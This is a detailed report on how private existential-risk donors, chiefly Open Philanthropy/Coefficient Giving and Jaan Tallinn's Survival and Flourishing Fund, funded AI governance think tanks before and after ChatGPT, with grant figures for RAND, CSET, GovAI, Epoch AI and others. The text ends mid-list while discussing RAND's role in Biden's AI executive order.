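# The growth of philanthropic funding for AI governance and policy research after ChatGPT

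## Who funds AI governance work out of fear of catastrophe, and what did they fund before ChatGPT?

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, standards bodies and international organisations make these, and researchers at universities and think tanks study them. Since 2015 a small group of private donors has funded part of this work because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their spending rose after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, but understanding that growth requires knowing what they had funded in the previous seven years.

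An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or to its chances of ever having a good future. The usual worry is an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can stop, but a war that AI starts or worsens would also count. Existential-risk funders are donors who support AI work mainly to make such outcomes less likely.

Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, has tended to describe its governance grants in slightly different terms. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated many of the grants, explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that they targeted "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not be able to do everything a person can. Muehlhauser's example was a handful of quite limited systems that automate parts of American and Russian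 nuclear command and, in the worst case, set off an accidental war. Open Philanthropy cared about AI on this scale because of longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. That motive places it among the existential-risk funders even where its grant pages never mention extinction.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook and Asana), and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still pays for most of the grants. AI is one of about a dozen causes the organisation funds. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple has given more than $4 billion through it, for causes including malaria vaccines and farm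 animal welfare.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. The rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021 and $18.1 million for 2022 across all of its causes, not just governance. Tallinn's budget has also depended on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. He made a five-year pledge in 2020, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts the minimum for 2024 at 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million.

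The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants. It pooled money from many donors, and its part-time managers, most of whom also worked in the field, chose the recipients. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. "EA" stands for effective altruism, the source of much of this philanthropy and a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing management recalled that few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began. The fund has since closed, and Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates the launch of its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to August 2026.

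Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly directs other people's donations. It offers grant recommendations to donors who give more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. It also runs pooled funds, including one for advanced AI.

The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it campaigns, receives grants and makes them. Open Philanthropy supported it every year from 2015 to 2018, at first to help pay for a round of academic grants in what was then a new field. In 2021 the institute received a gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

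The last of these funders was the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February 2022. By August, its grants for AI safety totaled roughly $32 million. The fund collapsed when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. The field therefore lost one of its biggest donors just as it gained public attention, which complicates any comparison of budgets before and after ChatGPT.

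### How a grant is made

At Open Philanthropy, a grant usually starts with a staff member rather than an application. A program officer, who is responsible for a field, comes across a promising person or organisation, talks to them and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the officer investigates what the money would pay for, what might go wrong and what the grantee would do with a larger or smaller sum. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives the typical length of an investigation as one to three months, or four to six for complex or multi-year commitments. Senior staff then approve or reject the grant.

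The organisation generally sends a formal grant recommendation to Good Ventures or another outside funder, which carries out legal checks, makes the final decision and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approved have been paid.

In the early years the donor was more closely involved in each decision. According to an Open Philanthropy post updated in March 2017, every grant needed the agreement of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director. Under a "50/40/10 rule", they had to be persuaded of the case for at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more, and the remaining 10% did not have to meet either test.

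Grant spending depends on how many officers there are to find and investigate grants, as well as on how much the donor is willing to give. Muehlhauser said in 2020 that annual spending on governance fluctuated greatly with staff time and the opportunities that turned up. Because investigations take months, work on a grant dated early 2023 may well have begun before ChatGPT was released.

Part-time "recommenders" (there were twelve in 2025) read the applications to SFF and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these estimates into proposed amounts, which Tallinn can adjust at the end. An applicant does not need to convince every recommender. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a $572,000 recommendation for a think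 tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Recommenders in one specialised group accounted for $538,000 of that, and those in the main group for only $34,000.

Funders give two kinds of support. General support goes to an organisation to spend as it sees fit, while project support pays for a specific purpose, such as one researcher's work or a training scheme. In December 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $246,564 to Georgetown University for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. General support is worth more to a think tank than the same sum for a project because it can cover rent and salaries and lets staff change direction when the politics change, but it gives the funder less say over the work it funds.

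US tax law allows an ordinary charity to lobby on legislation only as a minor part of its work, though publishing nonpartisan analysis of a bill does not count as lobbying. A private foundation must pay a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. Donors who want to campaign for a law therefore usually fund a different kind of non-profit, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction.

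### The governance portfolio in 2020

Muehlhauser opened the 2020 post with a story about nuclear weapons that shows what the funder hoped its money might do. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

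Foundations paid for expertise, and it reached legislators when they needed it. Muehlhauser limited the comparison to this point and cautioned against inferring that AI resembles loose warheads or calls for arms control. It is also a single case, picked because it worked, so it doesn't show how often foundations pay for a good report that no senator reads. Open Philanthropy accepted that risk under what it calls hits-based giving, in which a few large successes are supposed to make up for many grants that achieve little.

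A further difficulty with AI was that Muehlhauser did not know which laws to support. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Much of the money therefore went to research on how AI might develop and what would help. Some supported aims the funder already favoured, chiefly better methods for gaining strong assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended. Some funded scholarships and career advice to bring able people into the field, and the rest paid for advice and training for officials.

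A footnote to the post lists every grant since 2015 that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. There are 37. Muehlhauser estimated what share of each had supported governance as opposed to technical research or other causes, and put 22 of them above 90%, four between 35% and 90%, and eleven below 35%. (The shares were "just guesses", in Muehlhauser's words.) The last group includes the grants to the Future of Life Institute and to 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. The 22 grants that were almost wholly for governance went to these recipients:

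| Recipient | Grants | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 4 | 2017, 2018, 2020 (two) |
| Wilson Center | 3 | 2018, 2020 (two) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 1 | 2019 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | 1 | 2020 |
| Allan Dafoe's group at Yale and then Oxford, later GovAI | 3 | 2017, 2018, 2020 |
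| Researchers at George Mason, UCLA, MIT and Stanford | 4 | 2016, 2017, 2020 (two) |
| RAND, for work by Andrew Lohn, and Lohn directly | 2 | 2020 |
| WestExec and Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, consultancies of former US officials | 2 | 2020 |
| World Economic Forum | 1 | 2020 |
| Scholarships | 1 | 2020 |

The academic grants are roughly what one would expect from a funder concerned with the distant future. Dafoe, a political scientist, received support first at Yale and then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where his group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The grant to George Mason University was for the economist Robin Hanson.

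The first four rows, CNAS, the Wilson Center, CSET and CSIS, are all policy institutes in Washington, and together they received nine of the 22 grants. Washington-facing groups received more than half of the grants if we also count the two consultancies and RAND, a research organisation with a long history of work for the US military. The first CNAS grant dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The institutes did not have to share Open Philanthropy's fears, because it was willing to support work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI even if the people doing it had no interest in the subject. A grant to a Washington think tank in 2023 or 2024 is therefore not by itself a sign that the funder had changed course, though the amounts, the number of recipients and the kind of work they did could still have changed.

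Open Philanthropy made 14 of the 22 grants in 2020 and the other eight in the four years before. By number of grants, the governance programme was already speeding up two years before ChatGPT. The number of grants is a poor guide to the money involved, though, because one of them was far larger than almost everything else Open Philanthropy had funded in the area.

### The founding grant to CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that would focus first on AI, started with a five-year grant of $55 million, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and the founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, who had advised policymakers on AI while at Open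 Philanthropy, became director of strategy.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that if AI kept advancing quickly, calls for government action would become more frequent, and whether that action helped or hurt would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. The grant was meant to put well-informed advisers in place beforehand. Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may make an arms race worse. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former navy secretary Richard Danzig for CNAS, and had also paid for outreach about that report.

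Open Philanthropy listed as one risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI too early. It wrote that heavy government involvement, especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", but it trusted CSET to be cautious about this. In 2019, at least, the largest existential-risk funder was paying for advice to governments while hoping that they would not regulate much yet.

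Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more grants for general support in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years in August. According to an article on CSET's site, the August grant was $42 million and would sustain the centre through 2025. On either figure, Open Philanthropy had granted CSET more than $100 million before ChatGPT's release. Because these commitments covered several years, money promised in 2021 was still paying for CSET's work in 2023, when policymakers in Washington began asking for advice about AI in earnest.

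## How much did the money grow, and when?

The growth is hard to date because funders often promise money in one year and pay it over several, as Open Philanthropy did with CSET, and they seldom report governance separately. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews usually give one figure for all causes, or describe "global catastrophic risks" as a whole, a division that covers AI, pandemics and efforts to bring people into both fields. A year-by-year series for AI governance therefore has to combine several kinds of figure, and some years have none.

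### Rapid growth before ChatGPT, and a pause around it

Open Philanthropy was already growing fast when ChatGPT appeared. It recommended roughly $400 million in grants across all causes in 2021 and more than $650 million in 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. Grants for catastrophic risks grew especially fast, increasing more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff in that division only doubled (Berger 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Grant money per program staff member was therefore at least three and a half times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

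A sevenfold increase over three years is growth of more than 90% a year. Almost none of it can be due to ChatGPT, which came out only a month before the period ended. Berger gives no dollar figures for the division, but about 30% of everything Open Philanthropy had given through 2022 went to these areas. If 2022 was typical, the division gave roughly $200 million that year. This crude estimate includes pandemics as well as AI.

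The next year was much quieter. Open Philanthropy began 2023 with a pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks, after its available assets fell by about half during 2022 and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund upset its plans for the field. It lifted the pause early in the year and began to expand, but Berger described the expansion in 2023 as "more about staffing than funding". Grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. Open Philanthropy launched a big hiring round, from which it expected ten to fifteen new staff. In hindsight, Berger thought it had hired too slowly and so lacked the people to pursue all the opportunities that public interest in AI had created.

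Figures for technical research on making AI systems behave safely fit this account. Ajeya Cotra, who led that programme, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had recommended about $25 million in grants in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023. Cotra thought the total could easily double or more with enough people to evaluate grants.

The only 2023 figure for governance funding is a target. That autumn, Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on a governance team that aimed to distribute more than $100 million a year. One recruit would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year to advocacy on American AI policy alone. The advertisement did not include the team's actual spending, so the target is poor evidence of a jump in 2023. Governance grants may already have been running near $100 million a year, or the team may have been hiring because it was still well short.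 I think the second is slightly more likely, because teams usually advertise ambitions they have yet to meet.

### A doubling in 2025 and a larger jump in 2026

The later totals are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million in AI commitments for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to all causes rose by over 50% in 2025 to more than $1 billion, but its AI commitments grew about twice as fast.

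The size of the 2026 increase seems to have surprised even the people in charge of it. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping found new organisations takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted. By May, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, with more from other donors Coefficient advises.

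Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking by removing steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The grants also got bigger. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million to date were made in 2026, including $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.

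These totals cover what Coefficient calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people. Coefficient does not state the governance share, and its wording leaves unclear whether the totals include governance at all. The best figure for governance comes from a job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), which puts the amount the governance team moved in 2025 at over $140 million.

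| Year | AI total as Coefficient defines it | Technical safety | Governance and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not stated | about $25 million | not stated |
| 2023 | not stated | about $25 million by October | target of over $100 million a year |
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | not stated |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | over $140 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | not stated | not stated |

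If the $351 million for 2025 includes governance grants, they made up about 40% of it, and roughly $54 million remains after subtracting both governance and technical grants. If it excludes them, Coefficient's AI giving that year was closer to $490 million.

There is some evidence for each reading. The post with the totals cites a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and Muehlhauser was one of the two people who recommended it, which suggests that the totals include the governance team's grants. But Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* forecast that the division would make over $500 million in grants in 2025. The $351 million plus the $65 million that went to biosecurity is only $416 million. Adding another $140 million for governance brings the sum to $556 million, which fits the forecast better, though the forecast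 may have been too high.

For 2024, the same subtraction of technical grants from the total leaves $122 million, the most that governance could have received if the total includes it. The rise from a target of $100 million in 2023 to an actual $140 million in 2025 is substantial, but far less than a doubling.

Later years will be even harder to compare, because in July 2026 Coefficient moved American AI policy to a new team under Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress. Muehlhauser's team is now called "AI Governance & International Policy" and may still make some American grants during the handover, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Anyone extending the governance series past that date will need figures from both teams.

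### Tallinn's fund and the smaller donors

SFF's grants jumped in 2023 but fell back the next year. The figures below are approximate because many of the organisations SFF recommends money to work on several things, so an AI total depends on how one sorts them.

| Year | SFF, all causes | SFF, AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18 million | $7 million |
| 2023 | $30 million to $42 million (planned) | $30 million |
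| 2024 | $20 million | $13 million |
| 2025 | $34 million | $29 million |

The AI figure for 2023 includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also financed and that planned to give away about $5 million in its first round. Without it, the rise is smaller but still large. Of the $34 million for 2025, between $28 million and $31 million went to AI, depending on how one classifies organisations that work in two areas, and the rest went to biosecurity and other causes. Only the AI portion is comparable with the $13 million for AI safety in 2024.

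AI's share of SFF's money went from about two-thirds in 2024 to about 85% in 2025. Some of that shift occurred because several organisations that used to work on other risks have turned to AI in the last few years, and a grant to the same group can now count as AI funding. None of these figures separates governance from technical research.

SFF also accounts for only part of Tallinn's giving. The minimum he pledged for 2024 was more than twice what SFF distributed that year. Because the pledge depended on the price of ether, a change in his budget may have had nothing to do with AI.

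The Long-Term Future Fund did not grow in this period. It granted about $6.7 million in 2023, about two-thirds of it for AI safety, and about $5.4 million in 2024. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, it reported a shortfall of roughly $450,000 a month. Its successor's figures will not be comparable with these, because EA Funds has limited the new fund to AI and will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI.

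Longview's growth came later and looks more like Coefficient's. In 2023 it expected to advise on a little over $10 million. In 2025 it directed more than $60 million, over twice its 2024 figure. The total it reports having moved to AI risk since 2018 then rose by $177 million in about six months, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit whose causes include AI and animal welfare, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than three times its 2025 level.

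### Why the counts disagree

The AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database add up to $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of the $168 million that Coefficient reports for the same year, though both figures could be correct.

Part of the gap comes from grants missing from the database. It generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). If they supplied the same share of AI funding, the omission would explain only about $25 million of the $104 million gap. The omission matters more in later years, since these donors gave over $200 million in 2025.

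Open Philanthropy does not publish every Good Ventures grant, and those it does publish can appear months after the decision. At one point in 2025, its database listed $240 million in catastrophic-risk grants for the year, while staff expected the final figure to exceed $500 million. Coefficient's public list for its AI fund shows 184 grants for 2025, but its technical team alone made more than 200.

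Differences in what each count includes probably explain much of the rest. The $63.6 million is higher than the $46 million that Coefficient gives for technical safety in 2024, so it must include some other work, but it is too low to include everything that Coefficient counts. It may well leave out training programmes and career advice. Open Philanthropy listed "capacity building" as a separate focus area from AI, even though much of it prepared people to work on AI, and someone who searches the database for AI grants could easily miss it. Some governance grants may also be missing, because a count of "AI safety research" may or may not include a think tank that writes about export controls.

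Regranting, by contrast, inflates totals. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' totals counts that money twice. The $63.6 million excludes such grants. They are small (Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million in 2023), but Coefficient now advises dozens of other AI safety funders, which has increased the potential for double counting.

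The way multi-year grants are counted also affects the apparent size and timing of the growth. Good Ventures lists a three-year grant of $8,324,325 to CNAS for work on AI policy and governance, which followed earlier support in July 2022. Counting the grant by commitment puts the full $8.3 million in the year it was promised and nothing in the next two, while counting it by spending puts about $2.8 million in each year, assuming equal instalments.

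A single year's commitments can mislead badly when a few large grants dominate the total, as they do in AI governance. If a funder that had been giving CNAS $2.8 million every year switched to a three-year grant at the same annual rate, its commitments would triple in the year of the switch and then drop to zero for two years, while CNAS's budget stayed the same.

This difficulty also affects Berger's sevenfold increase. Open Philanthropy made its $55 million founding grant to CSET in 2019, the first year of the comparison. If the 2019 total included the whole grant, a sevenfold rise would put catastrophic-risk grants above $385 million in 2022. That would be more than half of the roughly $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year for all causes, which is hard to reconcile with a historical share of about 30%. Berger does not give the method, but the comparison probably spreads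 the CSET grant over several years or assigns it to a different year.

Longer grants could also inflate the figures for 2026. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. But the Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient had given the group over the previous four years combined, so Epoch's average annual funding from Coefficient still rose from less than $8.5 million to almost $23 million.

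### When the increase came

There was no general jump in funding in 2023. SFF's AI safety grants rose by about $23 million that year, less than the FTX Future Fund had given in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks barely increased. A projection made in July 2023 from grant records put the main funders' AI safety giving for the year about 30% below 2022, although its estimate for Open Philanthropy was probably too low.

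Growth in 2024 is harder to judge because Coefficient has given no comparable AI total for 2023. Its public database shows AI safety grants rising from about $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024, an increase of more than a third, but one or two multi-year grants could produce a change of that size. The first clear increase came in 2025, when Coefficient's AI commitments rose by $183 million. The 2026 increase will be at least $649 million if the forecast holds.

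The change after ChatGPT is less dramatic in percentage terms. Catastrophic-risk grants nearly doubled each year, on average, between 2019 and 2022, and AI commitments slightly more than doubled in 2025. Growth is clearly faster than before ChatGPT only in 2026, when AI commitments are set to almost triple.

ChatGPT may still have had an effect despite the delay. In 2023, Open Philanthropy decided to aim to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years, but it had to recruit and train grantmakers before it could spend the money well. The 2023 decision could therefore easily have affected the totals for 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for 2026, when spending went far beyond the planned doubling.

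The evidence on governance funding is thinner and points to steadier growth. Open Philanthropy had promised CSET alone about $47 million in 2021, its governance team was aiming for more than $100 million a year by late 2023, and it moved over $140 million in 2025. The share of the 2026 surge that has gone to governance is still unknown.

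## Which think tanks and research institutes received it, and for what?

Funding varied widely between recipients. Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI stayed close to $3 million between 2023 and 2025, while Epoch AI's 2026 renewal was larger than CSET's founding grant. The Center for AI Safety received an "exit grant" in October 2023, five months after it made headlines around the world.

The recipients also differed in how much they depended on this funding. RAND and CNAS had staff and a reputation in Washington before existential-risk funders took an interest in them, so a grant could add an AI programme to an institution that would have existed anyway. CSET, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) were built largely with these funders' money, and a grant to one of them often paid for the institution itself.

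### AI programmes at established institutions

RAND, which dates from the years after the Second World War, had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. In 2014 Good Ventures gave it $103,000 for a report unrelated to AI, on the consequences of legalising marijuana. A new Vermont law required the report without naming a source of funding, and RAND asked for money to write it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains that the funder's staff thought RAND's rates "fairly high" but expected a better report than the state would otherwise get.

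The AI money came on much looser terms. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, the former director of CSET. Matheny used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Several more gifts followed. The source for the last one in the table is Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, part of a website that republishes funders' grant records.

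| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, plus a China research centre and RAND's graduate school | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
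| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems | Longterm Wiki |

These gifts add up to $37 million, and Open Philanthropy made at least one more, in July 2024. SFF also gave about $1 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 could pay for a new programme, but RAND did not depend on it, since it was less than 5% of RAND's revenue for a year.

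Open Philanthropy filed the whole $10.5 million gift under "potential risks from advanced AI", although part of it went to China studies and a graduate school. The AI totals therefore include some money for work only loosely connected with AI.

RAND's gifts followed a change of leader as well as the release of ChatGPT. Jason Matheny had run White House policy on technology and national security before taking over RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). A month later, he named preventing technological disaster as one of his three priorities in RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022). Open Philanthropy had already granted $55 million for Matheny to start CSET, and it cited his past work when it explained its first gift to RAND. That gift also came soon after the funder lifted its pause on new commitments. Any of these could have led to a large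 grant in the spring of 2023, and we can't tell from the date alone how much each mattered.

Canary is an example of what the later money funded. RAND runs it with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and RAND's *Canary* describes the aim as understanding emerging risks before companies release new systems. RAND contributes its experience in policy research, and METR knows how to evaluate AI systems that act autonomously. The Audacious Project, through which donors jointly fund large projects, raised about $38 million for the work, including about $17 million for METR (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of that sum or an addition to it. The project involved RAND, a 75-year-old policy institute, in building technical tests of AI models rather than writing the reports expected of a think tank.

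CNAS also moved from a small project to a broad programme. In September 2021 it received $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. The later three-year grant of $8.3 million, about forty times as much per year, supported AI policy and governance in general. Not all of the increase can be a response to ChatGPT, because Open Philanthropy had made another grant to CNAS in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release.

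Some general-purpose institutes received much less. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, for example, got $636,000 from Open Philanthropy for two years of work, in which Jakob Mökander's team would publish papers on AI governance, hold roundtables and prepare briefings.

### Institutes that grew up on the funders' money

CSET's major expansion came before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of its funding between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The three-year grant of August 2021 was worth about $13 million a year and was still running when ChatGPT appeared.

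GovAI received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy had backed Allan Dafoe's research group in one form or another since 2017, and made another grant in December 2021, after the group had become GovAI. In May 2023 it gave $3 million for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*. It gave another $2.5 million in November 2024. Good Ventures also lists two further grants totaling $2,995,207, which Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* dates to February 2025.

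These grants totaled about $8.5 million in under two years, less than CSET received in a single year under its 2021 grant. GovAI researches AI governance, which governments had begun to ask about, and trains people who want to enter the field. Yet its grants barely grew. They did come closer together, with 18 months between the first and the second but only three between the second and the last pair, so GovAI may have had more to spend in 2025 than in 2023.

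IAPS grew faster. It studies AI policy and standards, international agreements and "compute governance" (overseeing AI through the specialised chips and data centres it needs). It received $3,011,895 in January 2024 for salaries and other running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, and another $828,049 in April (Good Ventures). A year later, it received $11,510,081 over two years for general support (Good Ventures). This raised its annual funding from Good Ventures by about half, from $3.8 million to $5.8 million, and let it hire without waiting for the next year's funding decision. SFF's 2025 recommendation of $572,000 was about a tenth of one year of that funding, which suggests that IAPS depends heavily on Good Ventures despite having other support.

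### Epoch AI and the uneven growth

Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in machine learning, such as how much computing power developers use to train their models, and forecasts when transformative AI might arrive. Although it is not a policy organization, its figures are useful to AI governance because policymakers who want to regulate the most powerful systems need to know how fast those systems are growing.

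Epoch received $1.96 million in June 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, and $6.9 million in April 2023. In February 2025 it received $4.1 million for two years (Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*), followed by the $68 million for three years. The earlier grants add up to $13 million, about a fifth of the renewal. Coefficient Giving says only that the renewal more than doubled its past support, so Epoch had probably received other grants too.

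Epoch is using the new money to roughly triple its capacity, expand its data and its tests of AI models, and begin work on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving says its own staff encouraged Epoch to propose a bigger plan. Large grants in 2026 therefore partly reflect what the funder wanted to spend, not just what the organisations had been unable to afford.

The renewal is eight times as large as the $8.5 million that GovAI received from 2023 to early 2025. GovAI and Epoch were on similar footing as late as February 2025, when GovAI got $3 million and Epoch got about $2.1 million for each of the next two years. The difference appeared only when Coefficient began to spend much faster in 2026, so I would not infer much from it about how the funder values forecasting relative to policy research.

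### The exit grant to the Center for AI Safety

Public attention alone cannot explain the pattern of grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $5.16 million in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). Open Philanthropy's investigations took long enough that it had almost certainly begun work on the grant before the chatbot came out. CAIS carries out technical research, recruits people into the field and argues publicly for reducing extinction risk.

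CAIS received another $1,433,000 in February 2023, mainly for a fellowship that paid philosophers to study AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Good Ventures also lists an April grant of $4,025,729 for general support, which brought the total to $10.6 million in about six months.

In May, CAIS, one of the grantees, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, and it received a great deal of publicity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts that the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments" two months earlier.

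In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), calling it an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of operations. Both Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* and Good Ventures give this amount. It was less than half of the general support CAIS had received that April. An exit grant gives an organisation time to find other donors or cut its costs before a funder leaves.

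Open Philanthropy did not announce a reason. It was still happy to be associated with the statement, which Berger listed first in March 2024 among the AI developments to which the funder's money had contributed. Open Philanthropy may have expected a famous organisation to find other donors more easily, but that is a guess. CAIS did find at least some money elsewhere, including $1 million from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*.

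Open Philanthropy supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in June 2023 and later gave it an exit grant of $423,500 for research and advocacy on AI safety policy (Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*).

### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October. The order directed the federal government to protect Americans from the risks of AI while promoting innovation, as summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

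RAND's role became part of a political dispute. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it. According to Cruz's letter, Politico had reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required companies to tell the government about their training of powerful models and the results of safety tests. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

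Nobody seems to dispute that RAND had some influence on the order, but accounts differ on whether it gave advice or wrote much of the text. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important action expected from the White House the following week.

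Cruz also argued that the order had adopted all six proposals that a RAND scientist had put to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, had asked the government to:

- make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who was using them;
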